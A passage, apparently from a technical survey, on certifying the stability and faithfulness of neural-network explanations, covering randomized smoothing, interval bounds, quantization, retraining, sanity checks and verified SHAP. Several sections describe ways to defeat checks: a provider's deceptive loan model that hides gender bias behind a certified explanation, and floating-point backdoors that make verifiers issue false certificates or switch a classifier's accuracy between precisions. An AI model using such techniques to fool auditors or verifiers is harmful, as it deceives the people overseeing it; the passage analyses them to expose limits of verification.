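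The overlap between the balls also disappears in large images. For an image with 150,528 colour values, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share practically none of their volume. Gaussian smoothing does not have this problem, because its certified radius depends only on the vote share and $\sigma$.

### Labelling each pixel

In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues certify individual pixels, so a user can see which parts of the map are stable. A single score for the whole map does not show this. They treat explanation as a form of image segmentation, in which a model assigns a label to every pixel.

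For each noisy copy, they compute an explanation and mark the top $K$% of pixels as 1 and the rest as 0. They then label a pixel important if its share of ones exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and unimportant if its share of zeros does. If neither share is high enough, the method abstains. Here $\tau$ is a vote share, not the error threshold used for interval certificates. The radius is the same for every labelled pixel:

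$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With their usual settings of $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, it is 0.15 × 0.674 = 0.10.

The statistical procedure comes from *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021). It can abstain on unstable pixels, because otherwise one such pixel could prevent a certificate for the whole map. A map of 224 × 224 pixels requires 50,176 tests, so a 0.1% chance of error in each could produce about 50 false labels. Fischer and colleagues therefore use stricter tests that limit the chance of even one false label in the map to 0.1%.

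The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of pixels. With 100 noisy copies, at least 96 must then give a pixel the same label to establish that the label's true vote share is above 75%. At $\tau = 0.95$, certifying a pixel takes at least 346 copies, even if they all agree. This is why Anani and colleagues could certify no pixels at that threshold with 100 copies.

Both papers state that a certified label stays the same throughout the radius, which is slightly too strong. A vote share just above 75% at the original input may fall to just above 50% at the edge of the radius. A pixel certified as important therefore cannot become unimportant, but the method may abstain on it.

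### Twelve explanation methods on ImageNet

Anani and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on five image classifiers: ResNet-18, ResNet-152, Wide ResNet-50-2, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16. They used 100 ImageNet images that two of these classifiers had labelled with high confidence. Five of the methods pass information back through the network: the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, integrated gradients, gradient times input and LRP. Another five, including Grad-CAM, weight the activations of a layer. The last two, Occlusion and RISE, cover parts of the image and measure how the score changes. The researchers did not run LRP or the original CAM method on the transformer.

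They measured localisation, the effect of deleting pixels, and the share of pixels that received a certified label. For localisation, they combined four images of different classes into a 2 × 2 grid and explained one class. The score is the share of pixels certified as important that fall in the correct image, so a random map scores about 25%. For deletion, they removed the pixels certified as important, starting with the most important, and recorded the classifier's confidence in the original class. The table summarises the clearest results for ResNet-18. "Input" and "final" refer to the layer at which they computed the explanation.

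| Method and layer | Share of pixels certified | Localisation | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, input | Highest at this layer | Near 100% at $K = 10$% | Among the steepest falls in confidence |
| LRP, input | Second highest at this layer | Near 100% at $K = 10$% | Among the steepest falls in confidence |
| Grad-CAM, input | Low | Around or below 25% | Smallest fall |
| Plain gradient and guided backpropagation, final | Highest at this layer | About 25% | Steep fall |

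RISE and LRP had the best overall balance. At the input layer, backpropagation methods other than LRP had almost no certified pixels. These methods include the plain gradient, which is the explanation that interval methods certify. The gradient still had a high localisation score because the score excludes uncertified pixels. A map with only ten pixels certified as important would score 90% if nine of them were in the correct image.

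At the final layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation produced almost the same grid-like pattern for every image. The pattern was very stable but did not locate the object. Deleting the pixels in the pattern still reduced the classifier's confidence sharply. Anani and colleagues attribute this to the damage that removing a grid of pixels does to an image. The deletion score alone would therefore make these maps look informative.

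A small $K$ can also inflate the share of certified pixels. Suppose each noisy map were a random ranking and $K$ were 5%. Each pixel would fall outside the top 5% in about 95% of maps, and with 100 copies, about 44% of pixels would get the 96 votes needed to be certified as unimportant. With enough copies, nearly all would be certified. At $K = 50$%, practically none would. The number of certified important pixels is therefore more informative than the total.

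### Compared with interval certificates

An interval certificate bounds the network's own gradient at every input in the box, whereas a smoothing certificate covers an explanation combined over noisy copies of the image. With $\sigma = 0.15$ and 150,528 colour values, a typical copy is 0.15 × √150,528 ≈ 58 away from the original image, while the certified radius is 0.10. Practically no copy falls within that radius, so the network's own gradient could change sharply there without affecting the certificate.

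Interval methods usually limit the change to each feature separately, while Gaussian smoothing limits the total length of the change. Wicker and colleagues tested colour images of skin with 2,352 values, each of which could change by 0.025. Changing every value by that amount gives a total length of 1.2, which is 12 times the radius of 0.10. But a change of length 0.10 can be concentrated in a single value, changing it by four times the limit Wicker and colleagues set for each value.

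Smoothing could cover a whole box if the certified radius reached the box's corners. For a 224 × 224 colour image and changes of up to 0.025 per value, the radius would have to be 9.7. At $\tau = 0.75$, this requires noise with a standard deviation of 14, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, which would make the image unrecognisable.

Unlike an interval certificate, which is a proof, a smoothing certificate can be false if the random noise happens to give misleading vote shares. With the settings Anani and colleagues used, this can happen for at most one map in 1,000 on average. Using more noisy copies can reduce the risk further, so for most purposes it matters less than the difference in what the two kinds of certificate cover.

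Smoothing scales to much larger networks. Wicker and colleagues certified networks with slightly over half a million parameters, usually after special training. Anani and colleagues certified explanations for already trained classifiers such as VGG-11, which has more than 130 million parameters. The procedure needs only the explanations, so the network can contain any kind of layer.

However, smoothing usually takes more computation per image than interval propagation, which takes about as much work as four forward passes. Smoothing a plain gradient with 100 copies takes 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Smoothing RISE with 100 copies takes 600,000 forward passes, because each explanation already requires running the network on 6,000 masked images.

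These smoothing certificates cover only changes to the input. If a developer retrains the network or slightly alters its weights, the old vote shares no longer apply. Cohen and colleagues' theorem makes no assumptions about the function it smooths, so one could also add noise to the parameters. But the result would explain a vote over many altered networks, and none of these papers tests this. Interval propagation covers parameter changes directly, with or without changes to the input.

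## Which changes a certificate covers and which it leaves out

An interval certificate covers only changes inside a box chosen beforehand. Wicker and colleagues define the guarantee for a given network, input and loss. A full statement of it must also name the explanation method, the box, and the threshold and the measure it applies to. Changing any of these can void the guarantee, and several change in ordinary use.

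### The terms of the guarantee

The network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has gradient (2, 0) at (1, 0.5) and keeps it when each feature changes by up to 0.2. But at (1, 0.9), the second ReLU's input is only 0.1, and a box of the same size contains inputs whose gradient is (1, 1). Each input therefore needs its own calculation. Kwiatkowska and Zhang distinguish this local robustness from global robustness, which concerns the whole input space. Wicker and colleagues certified 73% of blood cell images. That rate estimates how often new images will pass, but it doesn't certify any of them.

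Whether an explanation changes depends on the explanation method, even where the gradient is constant. Over the same box around (1, 0.5), gradient times input assigns the first feature a score of $2x_1$, which ranges from 1.6 to 2.4. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same values.

Replacing the score with the loss has a similar effect. If a logistic function turns this score into a probability, the first entry of the loss gradient ranges in size from 0.17 to 0.34 over the box, although the score's gradient is constant. Anders and colleagues note that explanation maps conventionally use the score before the final softmax, so a certificate for the loss would not cover them. Computing the loss also requires the correct label, which a bank doesn't have for a new applicant.

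The box for the medical images let each pixel value change by 0.025, on a scale from 0 to 1. Darkening an image by 10% changes a white pixel by 0.1, and shifting it by one pixel can turn a black pixel white. Both changes fall outside the box, although a person would consider them minor. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call for certificates that cover changes such as different lighting and the movement of objects.

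A certificate can hold for thresholds other than the one tested. If no allowed change can produce an error of 1.2, none can produce an error of 1.5. A targeted certificate holds for any smaller threshold, but only for the target it names. The twenty targets in the medical experiments were small squares near the corners of the image, so those certificates do not rule out an explanation that moves from one part of a lung to another. The reachable set doesn't depend on the target, so checking another target requires no new pass through the network.

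### A weight of zero

In the loan example, the honest model's weights on gender, income and tax (the redundant feature) are (0.9, 0.1, 0), and the deceptive model's are (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

Wicker and colleagues let each weight change by at most a proportion $\gamma$ of its own size, so the weight on tax, which starts at zero, can't change however large $\gamma$ is. The weight on income can reach 400.1 only if $\gamma$ is at least 4000. With $\gamma = 0.025$, the honest model's certificate has widths of 0.045, 0.005 and 0. This certificate is correct, but it doesn't cover the deceptive model.

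A box that let every weight move by the same absolute amount would cover weights that are zero, but it would have to be large. Adding the redundant expression 0.9 times, which is enough to bring tax level with gender, moves the weight on tax by 0.9. A box that large also lets the weight on gender fall to zero, so no useful certificate is possible.

Wicker and colleagues certify networks against changes of 2.5% in every weight, but acknowledge that, in principle, some classifier outside this range will always corrupt the gradient. A theorem by Anders and colleagues supports this. They prove that every classifier has a twin with the same outputs on the data and an almost freely chosen explanation. The theorem doesn't specify how far the parameters have to move to reach that twin, but in the loan example they have to move outside every relative box.

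### Rounding the weights

Phones and other small devices often store each weight as an 8-bit integer to save memory. A simple symmetric scheme uses 255 evenly spaced values from $-M$ to $M$, where $M$ is the size of the layer's largest weight. Rounding to the nearest value moves a weight by at most half a step, which is $M/254$, or about 0.4% of $M$. This is sure to stay within 2.5% of a weight $w$ only if

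$$\frac{M}{254} \le 0.025\,|w|, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad |w| \ge 0.16\,M.$$

Rounding to 8 bits can move any weight smaller than $0.16M$ out of the certified box, where $M$ is the magnitude of the layer's largest weight, and the guarantee no longer holds if even one weight leaves. If a layer's weights follow a bell curve and the largest is four standard deviations from zero, nearly half of them are smaller than $0.16M$, and rounding moves about a quarter of all weights by more than 2.5% of their own value. With 4 bits, half a step is 7% of $M$, so even weights close to the maximum can leave the box.

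An explanation may stay the same even when the weights leave the box. In *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026) measured how rounding affected the explanations of five image classifiers they trained to tell pizza from steak and motorbikes from bicycles. Their rounding method chooses weights that keep each layer's output close to the original, so it can move a weight by more than half a step. The table gives the average correlation between the explanations before and after rounding, where 1 is a perfect match.

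| Network | Grad-CAM, 8-bit | Grad-CAM, 4-bit | LIME, 8-bit | LIME, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

Rounding reduced accuracy only slightly, so checking accuracy would not reveal these differences. Neither method is the plain gradient, and LIME samples altered images at random, so some of its variation may not come from rounding. Other kinds of compression can have the same effect. *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation* (2020) gives examples of compressed networks that still predicted the correct label but produced different maps.

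The rounded networks' explanations are not necessarily worse. Rabbi and colleagues removed the pixels that each explanation ranked highest and found that confidence fell about as much as it had for the original network. They conclude that a developer has to decide whether an explanation should describe the original model or the one in use. The simplest way to get a certificate is to round first and certify the rounded network. The interval method also accepts a different range for each weight, so a developer could instead certify the original network with each weight allowed to vary by up to half a rounding step.

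### Fine-tuning and retraining

Companies also update their models as new data arrive. *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023) measured the change from fine-tuning at only about 1% of the length of the whole parameter vector. But a small overall change can hide large changes in individual weights. If a model has weights of 1 and 0.01 and the second one doubles, the vector changes by 1% and that weight by 100%. In the language models that *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) examines, fine-tuning also changed some weight matrices considerably more than others in the same layer.

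*On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) measures changes in both parameters and explanations. The networks had five layers of 50 units, and one was trained to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, first on data up to 2011 and then on the full dataset. Fine-tuning moved the parameters by 1.53 and the gradient by 0.122 on average. Retraining from the original starting weights moved the parameters more than twice as far, by 3.50, but the gradient by only 0.150, so distance in parameter space is a poor guide to how much an explanation changes.

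The ranking of features changed much more than one would expect from these distances. After retraining, only 18% of test cases kept the same three top features with the same signs, although accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 93.7%. On HELOC, a dataset of loan applications, Meyer and colleagues added a little random noise to the training data and retrained, and only 7% of applicants kept the same top three. With SmoothGrad, those shares were 91% and 90%, respectively.

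Stronger weight decay reduced the average change in the gradient on the life-expectancy data from 0.150 to 0.003, probably in part because the gradients were smaller. Accuracy after retraining was about one point lower.

Meyer and colleagues describe an applicant who is told that a bank refused them mainly because of a low salary, and who then earns more. By then the bank has updated its model, which now relies mainly on the credit score. Certifying the new model takes little computation, but the new certificate doesn't cover the explanation the applicant already received. To guarantee that explanation across the update, the bank would need a box that contains both models.

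### Who the guarantee restrains

The guarantee works best against a customer who alters an application. The bank sees only the altered version, so it centres the box on that. If the honest application also lies in the box, the certified widths limit how far the explanations of the two versions can differ. The customer can avoid this limit only by misstating something by more than the box allows.

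An outsider who can overwrite the model's weights has no reason to stay within the box the certificate covers. Wicker and colleagues tested their networks against a version of the attack by Heo and colleagues that had to stay within it. An accident can also take a weight outside the box, since flipping one bit in the exponent of a stored weight at least doubles or halves it. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes, detects tampering of any size without a certificate. The parameter certificate is more useful for small changes that the owner expects and accepts, such as mild rounding.

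The certificate barely restrains the provider who chooses the model, because the box is centred on whatever model the provider submits. A bank could submit the deceptive loan model. Its gradient is the same for every applicant, so its input widths are zero for a box of any size. With $\gamma = 0.025$, the weight on gender never exceeds 0.93 and the weight on income never falls below 390, so the certificate would correctly prove that gender always ranks last. Yet Wicker and colleagues cite attacks that hide a model's bias as one reason to certify against parameter changes, and the provider has the strongest motive to hide it.

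### The network that runs

Certificates usually apply to a network computed in exact real arithmetic, but computers round after almost every operation, so the result can depend on the precision and order of the operations. For example, calculating $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$ from left to right gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

Rounding errors seem to matter little for an honestly trained network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) searched three ordinary image classifiers for rounding errors that break certificates for predictions. Murray found them only when the permitted change to the input was between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and found none among the test images at the usual limits of 0.14 to 0.3.

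Murray showed that an adversary who controls a network's weights can cause a formally verified certifier to issue false certificates. He added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted the effect at the output. The two changes would almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers leave rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. At least 370 certificates were false for a similar CIFAR-10 network.

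Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used the same weakness to build backdoors. They inserted sums like the one above into a digit classifier so that it worked normally on some systems and gave wrong answers on others. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time instead of one. They tried eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every one missed at least two of the backdoors.

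Both papers concern predictions, but a switch that changes what a network computes can also change its gradient. Even without a switch, rounding can turn off a ReLU unit whose certified lower bound is barely above zero, which makes the gradient jump. Szász and colleagues show that interval propagation remains sound if it follows the exact order, precision and rounding rules of the system in use. Murray's certifier adds a bound on the rounding error, which for explanations would have to cover the backward pass too. With either approach, the certificate has to specify the arithmetic as well as the weights, so a hash of the weights file is not enough.

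Someone also has to check that the provider is running the certified model. A bank could certify one model, use it to produce explanations, and make its decisions with another. Comparing outputs on real applicants may not reveal this, because the honest and deceptive loan models give the same outputs for all of them. Testing an impossible applicant would reveal it. For a woman with an income of 1 and tax of 0.41 instead of 0.40, the honest model still gives −0.8, while the deceptive one gives −10.8. But a bank that recognises such tests can run the certified model on them, so an auditor needs access to the system that makes the decisions.

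## Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

An explanation may be wrong even if its certificate covers the network in use and every change that could occur. For example, a method could return the same map, with a bright spot in the centre, for every image. No change to the input or the parameters would alter this map, so its widths are all zero, but it contains no information about the network.

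### Stability, faithfulness and truth

An explanation is stable if it changes little under small perturbations, and faithful if it correctly shows what the model's output depends on. Stability, faithfulness and the correctness of the model's output are separate properties, and any one can fail while the other two hold.

Airlines often charge for a parcel by its weight or its volume, whichever gives the larger figure. A network that has learned this rule exactly has a gradient of (1, 0) when weight sets the charge and (0, 1) when volume does. For a parcel near the boundary, a few grams change the explanation completely, so it is unstable even though it is faithful to the rule.

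In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine a network that detects knee arthritis from a hospital's tag on the X-ray. A map that always highlighted the joint would be stable and medically sensible but unfaithful, because the network relies on the tag. Highlighting the tag instead would make the map faithful, and it could also be stable, but the network would still be wrong about arthritis.

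### More noise, less information

Making an explanation more stable can make it less faithful, a trade-off that Tan and Tian studied in 2023. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, is an example. The network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ has different gradients at (1, 0.5) and (1, 1.1). The table gives the exact averages for increasing amounts of noise.

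| Standard deviation of the noise | Explanation at (1, 0.5) | Explanation at (1, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0.3 | (1.88, 0.12) | (1.41, 0.59) |
| 1 | (1.49, 0.22) | (1.40, 0.46) |
| 10 | (1.06, 0.03) | (1.06, 0.06) |

In the last row the two explanations are almost identical. Both give $x_2$ almost no credit, although at (1, 1.1) the score rises as fast with $x_2$ as with $x_1$. With enough noise, each unit is on in about half the copies whatever the input, so every explanation approaches (1, 0). A little noise can still help, because an average over nearby inputs may describe a neighbourhood better than the slope at a single point.

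### Randomising the parameters

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a test that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or in one layer at a time, and compares the explanations before and after. For the linear function $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. A map that barely changes cannot reflect what the network learned, so a map that never changes fails the test.

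In a second test, the tester trains another network on the same data with shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the network's parameters or its training data. Guided backpropagation passes only positive values back through each ReLU, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with Grad-CAM. Their maps can look convincing, but so can the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using the classifier.

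An explanation passes the randomisation test only if it depends on the model's parameters, and a parameter certificate limits that dependence. An explanation can satisfy both because the certificate covers changes of a few per cent in each weight, while the test replaces the weights entirely.

Passing the test does not establish faithfulness. A method that explained the linear function by $(w_2, w_1)$ would respond to every change in the weights but assign each weight to the wrong feature. Researchers still use the test as evidence of faithfulness. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which presents an image classifier with patch-by-patch explanations, found that randomising the weights changed its maps considerably and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, which the test cannot show.

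Failing the test is not conclusive either, because even a random network's map may follow the object when each image contains one object on an empty background. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data. It used images containing several objects and trained separate models to predict, for example, the digit or the shape in the same picture. A faithful map should then highlight a different object for each model. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both passed this version, so it gave no reason to prefer either.

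### Planting a false clue

Adebayo and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly by training networks to rely on a known clue. They added a tag reading "MGH", a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. The tag went on hand X-rays of children before puberty.

To check that a network had learned the clue, they added the clue to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the clue's class. Networks that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the clue. Normal networks switched less than 10% of the time for every clue and class.

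They then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on two sets of X-rays and a set of dog photographs. These methods could reveal a tag or stripes to someone who already suspected the clue and had an image containing it. The methods worked less well for the blurred background, and they sometimes made a normal network appear to rely on a clue it did not use.

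For images without the clue, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish the two kinds of network, and people who weren't warned about the clue could not find it with the explanations they saw. An engineer would have an even harder time, because they would have no normal network to compare with.

A stability certificate would not have helped. Suppose a network's score is $x + 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$, where $x$ measures the disease and $t$ is the brightness of the place where the tag appears. Without the tag, $t$ is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0). The gradient stays the same while $t$ changes by less than 0.5, so the certified bounds on it would have zero width for any smaller box. The explanation is correct for small changes but misses the effect of adding the full tag, which raises $t$ to 1 and the score by 5.

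The negative result may not apply to every method. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation on this task and concluded that some may be able to detect unknown clues.

### Requirements that conflict

Some failures come from what users expect an explanation to do. Sarpong and Commey cite a theorem by Bilodeau and others showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. A simpler conflict can arise with only one feature.

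Attributions cannot always both add up to the change in the score from a baseline, as integrated gradients do, and show by their signs whether the score would rise or fall if a feature increased slightly. Consider two functions of one feature that are both 0 at the baseline, $x = 0$, and 1 at the input, $x = 1$. The first rises steadily, while the second climbs to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls steadily. To equal the change in score, the attribution must be 1 for both functions, but this has the wrong sign for the second, which is falling at the input. The gradients at the input, 1 and −2, have the right signs, but −2 does not equal the change in score.

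Explanation methods often disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and others compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two conflicting explanations could each have a valid stability certificate. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every method rests on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and that studies should report them.

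### What a narrow width guarantees

The best reply on behalf of certificates is that a gradient with narrow certified widths describes the model's behaviour throughout the box. For any input $x'$ in the box, adding up the slopes along the straight line from $x$ gives the exact change in the score:

$$f(x') - f(x) = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x + t(x'-x)\big)\cdot(x'-x)\,dt.$$

The whole line lies in the box, so no gradient along it differs from the original gradient $v$ by more than $\delta_i$ in entry $i$, where $\delta_i$ is the certified width. Replacing all these gradients with $v$ therefore causes an error of at most

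$$\left|f(x') - f(x) - v\cdot(x'-x)\right| \;\le\; \sum_i \delta_i\,|x'_i - x_i| \;\le\; \sum_i \delta_i\,\varepsilon_i.$$

This is a first-order expansion with a proven limit on its error. For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5), the widths are zero when each feature can move by up to 0.2, so the gradient (2, 0) predicts every score in the box exactly. When each feature can move by up to 0.3, both widths are 1 and the error bound is 0.6. The largest actual error is 0.1, at (0.7, 0.8), where the gradient predicts a score of 1.4 and the network gives 1.5.

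Different methods also agree where the model is linear, if they use the same reference point. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that a feature's SHAP value in a linear model is its weight times its distance from the average reference value. Integrated gradients gives the same result if the baseline is that average. In a certified box with zero widths, all these methods therefore agree if their reference points lie inside the box. But a typical reference, such as a black image, lies far outside a box that lets each pixel change by 0.025.

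A certificate for parameter changes at a fixed input gives no such guarantee, because it does not limit how much the gradient changes as the input moves. Training for local linearity can make the guarantee cover a larger box, but it also changes the network, so the resulting explanation is faithful to the new one.

The guarantee also applies equally to every input in the box, including inputs that cannot occur. The bank's deceptive loan model is linear everywhere, so its gradient predicts every change in the score exactly. The explanation is completely faithful to the function, but it hides the discrimination because no real applicant's income changes without their tax changing too.

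### Feature sets that fix the prediction

Other guarantees connect the explanation to the prediction. In *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026) compute a set of features that, if held fixed, provably keeps the prediction the same even when all the other features change by up to $\varepsilon$.

Suppose the two-unit network approves a loan when the score is above 1.7, and each feature can move by 0.3 from (1, 0.5). If $x_1$ stays at 1, the score is 2 for every allowed value of $x_2$, so approval is guaranteed. If $x_1$ can move, the score can fall to 1.4, so the explanation is $x_1$ alone.

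The basic algorithm goes through the features one at a time. It lets each feature vary together with those it has already released, and uses a verifier to check whether the prediction can change. If the verifier proves that it cannot, the algorithm releases the feature. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the feature stays fixed and becomes part of the explanation.

On large networks, the verifier often runs out of time on a feature. The older procedure then fixed that feature too, which left a smaller space to search for later counterexamples. De Palma and colleagues instead mark it as unknown and let it vary in later queries. The explanation then has two levels, with features that have a counterexample ranked above the unknown ones. Their program, FaVeX, saves time by testing features in groups, reusing earlier case splits, and starting each search for a counterexample from the last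 input that came close to being one.

The table gives average results on MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels. The convolutional networks use the two-level definition.

| Network | ReLU units | Largest change per pixel | Pixels in the explanation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 71 | 21 seconds |
| Two hidden layers of 50 | 100 | 0.2 | 83 | 48 seconds |
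| Three layers, convolutional | About 25,000 | 0.25 | 255 | 10 minutes |
| Seven layers, convolutional | About 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 74 minutes |

On the largest network, computing an explanation under the older definition took four hours per image and yielded no counterexamples, while the new definition yielded counterexamples for 207 of the 457 pixels. But the full explanation covers more than half the image, and these figures are averages over only three images. De Palma and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are small compared with many in real use.

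A map that is the same for every image can pass as a verified set only if keeping its pixels fixed guarantees the prediction for every image. But the set depends on $\varepsilon$. If the prediction already holds when every pixel can change by $\varepsilon$, no pixel needs to stay fixed and the explanation is empty. The convolutional networks were trained to withstand changes of up to 0.2, and De Palma and colleagues tested them at 0.25.

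The explanation can also depend on the order in which the algorithm checks the features. If a bank approves anyone with enough money in either of two accounts, and an applicant has enough in both, the algorithm drops whichever account it checks first and returns the other as the explanation. Both answers are correct, so a verified set is a sufficient reason for the prediction but not necessarily the only one.

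*Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* reverses the guarantee by letting the highlighted features change while the rest stay fixed. For example, a user might want to know whether a network could mistake a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign. The method ranks pixels by how strongly they affect that mistake, then uses binary search to find the largest set of top-ranked pixels that can all change by $\varepsilon$ without causing it. The core guarantee covers only the chosen alternative, so the network could still mistake the stop sign for something else.

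### Provable limits on Shapley values

SHAP divides a prediction among the features by measuring how much each one adds to different combinations of the others. The value of feature $i$ is

$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\Big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big),$$

where $n$ is the number of features. The term $v(S)$ is the network's average output when the features in $S$ keep their values and the rest come from reference data.

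For the two-unit network at (1, 0.5) with a baseline of (0, 0), adding $x_1$ raises the score by 2 if $x_2$ is absent and by 1.5 if it is present. The SHAP value of $x_1$ is the average, 1.75, and the remaining 0.25 goes to $x_2$. With the same baseline, integrated gradients assigns 2 to $x_1$ and 0 to $x_2$. Computing either explanation exactly does not show which one a user needs.

With 25 features there are over 33 million combinations, and the number doubles with each extra feature, so programs usually estimate SHAP values from samples. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues instead starts with a single group containing all the combinations and uses linear bounds to compute a range for what a feature can add anywhere in the group. In the example, $x_1$ adds between 1.5 and 2, so its SHAP value lies in that range. If the range is too wide, the algorithm splits the group according to whether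 another feature is present, and weights the new bounds by each group's share of the SHAP formula. Splitting on $x_2$ gives exactly 1.75.

If the bounds show that a feature adds the same amount throughout a group, the group does not need to be split further. For a linear model, the first step gives the exact answer.

Boetius and colleagues' method took a median of 316 seconds to compute exact values for a network with 25 input features and two hidden layers of 32 units. The standard exact program ran out of memory on every dataset with more than 20 features. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, their method took 13 seconds to bound every value to within 10% of the network's output, but it could not compute exact values. It failed to produce tight bounds on three other datasets, with 28, 56 and 58 features.

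They also explained a digit classifier after grouping the input pixels into an 8 × 8 grid. The computation took 34 seconds despite $2^{64}$ possible combinations of grid cells, because the output was constant across many of them.

Exact SHAP values can mislead in the same way as exact gradients. Suppose the average applicant to the deceptive bank has a gender code of 0, an income of 0.5 and tax of 0.2. For a woman with an income of 1 and tax of 0.4, the exact values are −0.9 for gender, 200.05 for income and −200 for tax. The algorithm would prove these values in one step, but gender would still look negligible. Boetius and colleagues say they aim to compute SHAP exactly, not to defend its foundations.

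### Revealing more of the input

A guarantee that takes less computation tests whether the model keeps its prediction as more of the input is revealed beyond the parts highlighted by the explanation. In an example from *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a classifier recognises a loggerhead turtle from the highlighted parts of a photograph, but revealing three more patches changes its prediction to a coral reef.

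Their measure, soft stability, is the share of all ways of revealing up to $r$ extra features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by trying random additions. To be within a margin $a$ of the true share, with a chance of error of at most $q$, the number of samples must be at least

$$\frac{\ln(2/q)}{2a^2}.$$

With both set to 0.1, the number is 150. It does not depend on the size of the network or the input, and the calculation needs only the model's predictions. Jin and colleagues used it on image classifiers such as ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and on the language model RoBERTa.

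The explanation for each image was the top quarter of its 196 patches. On images, LIME and SHAP gave more stable explanations than the gradient-based methods, and all the methods did better than a random choice of patches. The methods were harder to tell apart on text.

Jin and colleagues also use sampling to certify what they call hard stability, which requires every addition to leave the prediction unchanged, but sampling cannot prove this. With 147 hidden patches, there are about 530,000 ways to reveal up to three. If the prediction stays the same in all 150 samples, one can be 90% confident that no more than about 1.5% of the additions change it, but that could still be about 8,000 additions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that such statistical certificates may be insufficient in some high-stakes settings.

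Soft stability can also be high for a wrong explanation, because it compares the prediction after more patches are added with the prediction from the highlighted patches alone, not with the prediction for the full image. If an explanation of the turtle photograph highlighted only coral, the classifier might predict "coral reef" and keep predicting it as more coral patches were added. Running the classifier once on the highlighted patches and comparing the result with the full-image prediction would reveal the mistake.

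## Whether a certificate gives people reason to trust an explanation

People can see a stable and faithful explanation and still rely on a network when they shouldn't. Wicker and colleagues describe explanations as a principal way to establish trust in a model, and argue that fragile explanations erode that trust. But people should lose trust in a bad model, so a certificate that raises trust is an improvement only if the model deserves it.

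### Trust that depends on the model

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) treats trust as an attitude of the user and trustworthiness as a property of the model. It uses the word "contract" for what the user expects of the model, such as correct predictions or no discrimination. A person trusts the model if they believe it will fulfil the contract and accept the risk that it won't. The model is trustworthy if it can fulfil the contract.

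Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, researchers can measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure their trust again. If someone trusts a model because it has a polished interface, their trust will stay the same when its predictions get worse, so that trust is unwarranted even if the model is good. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

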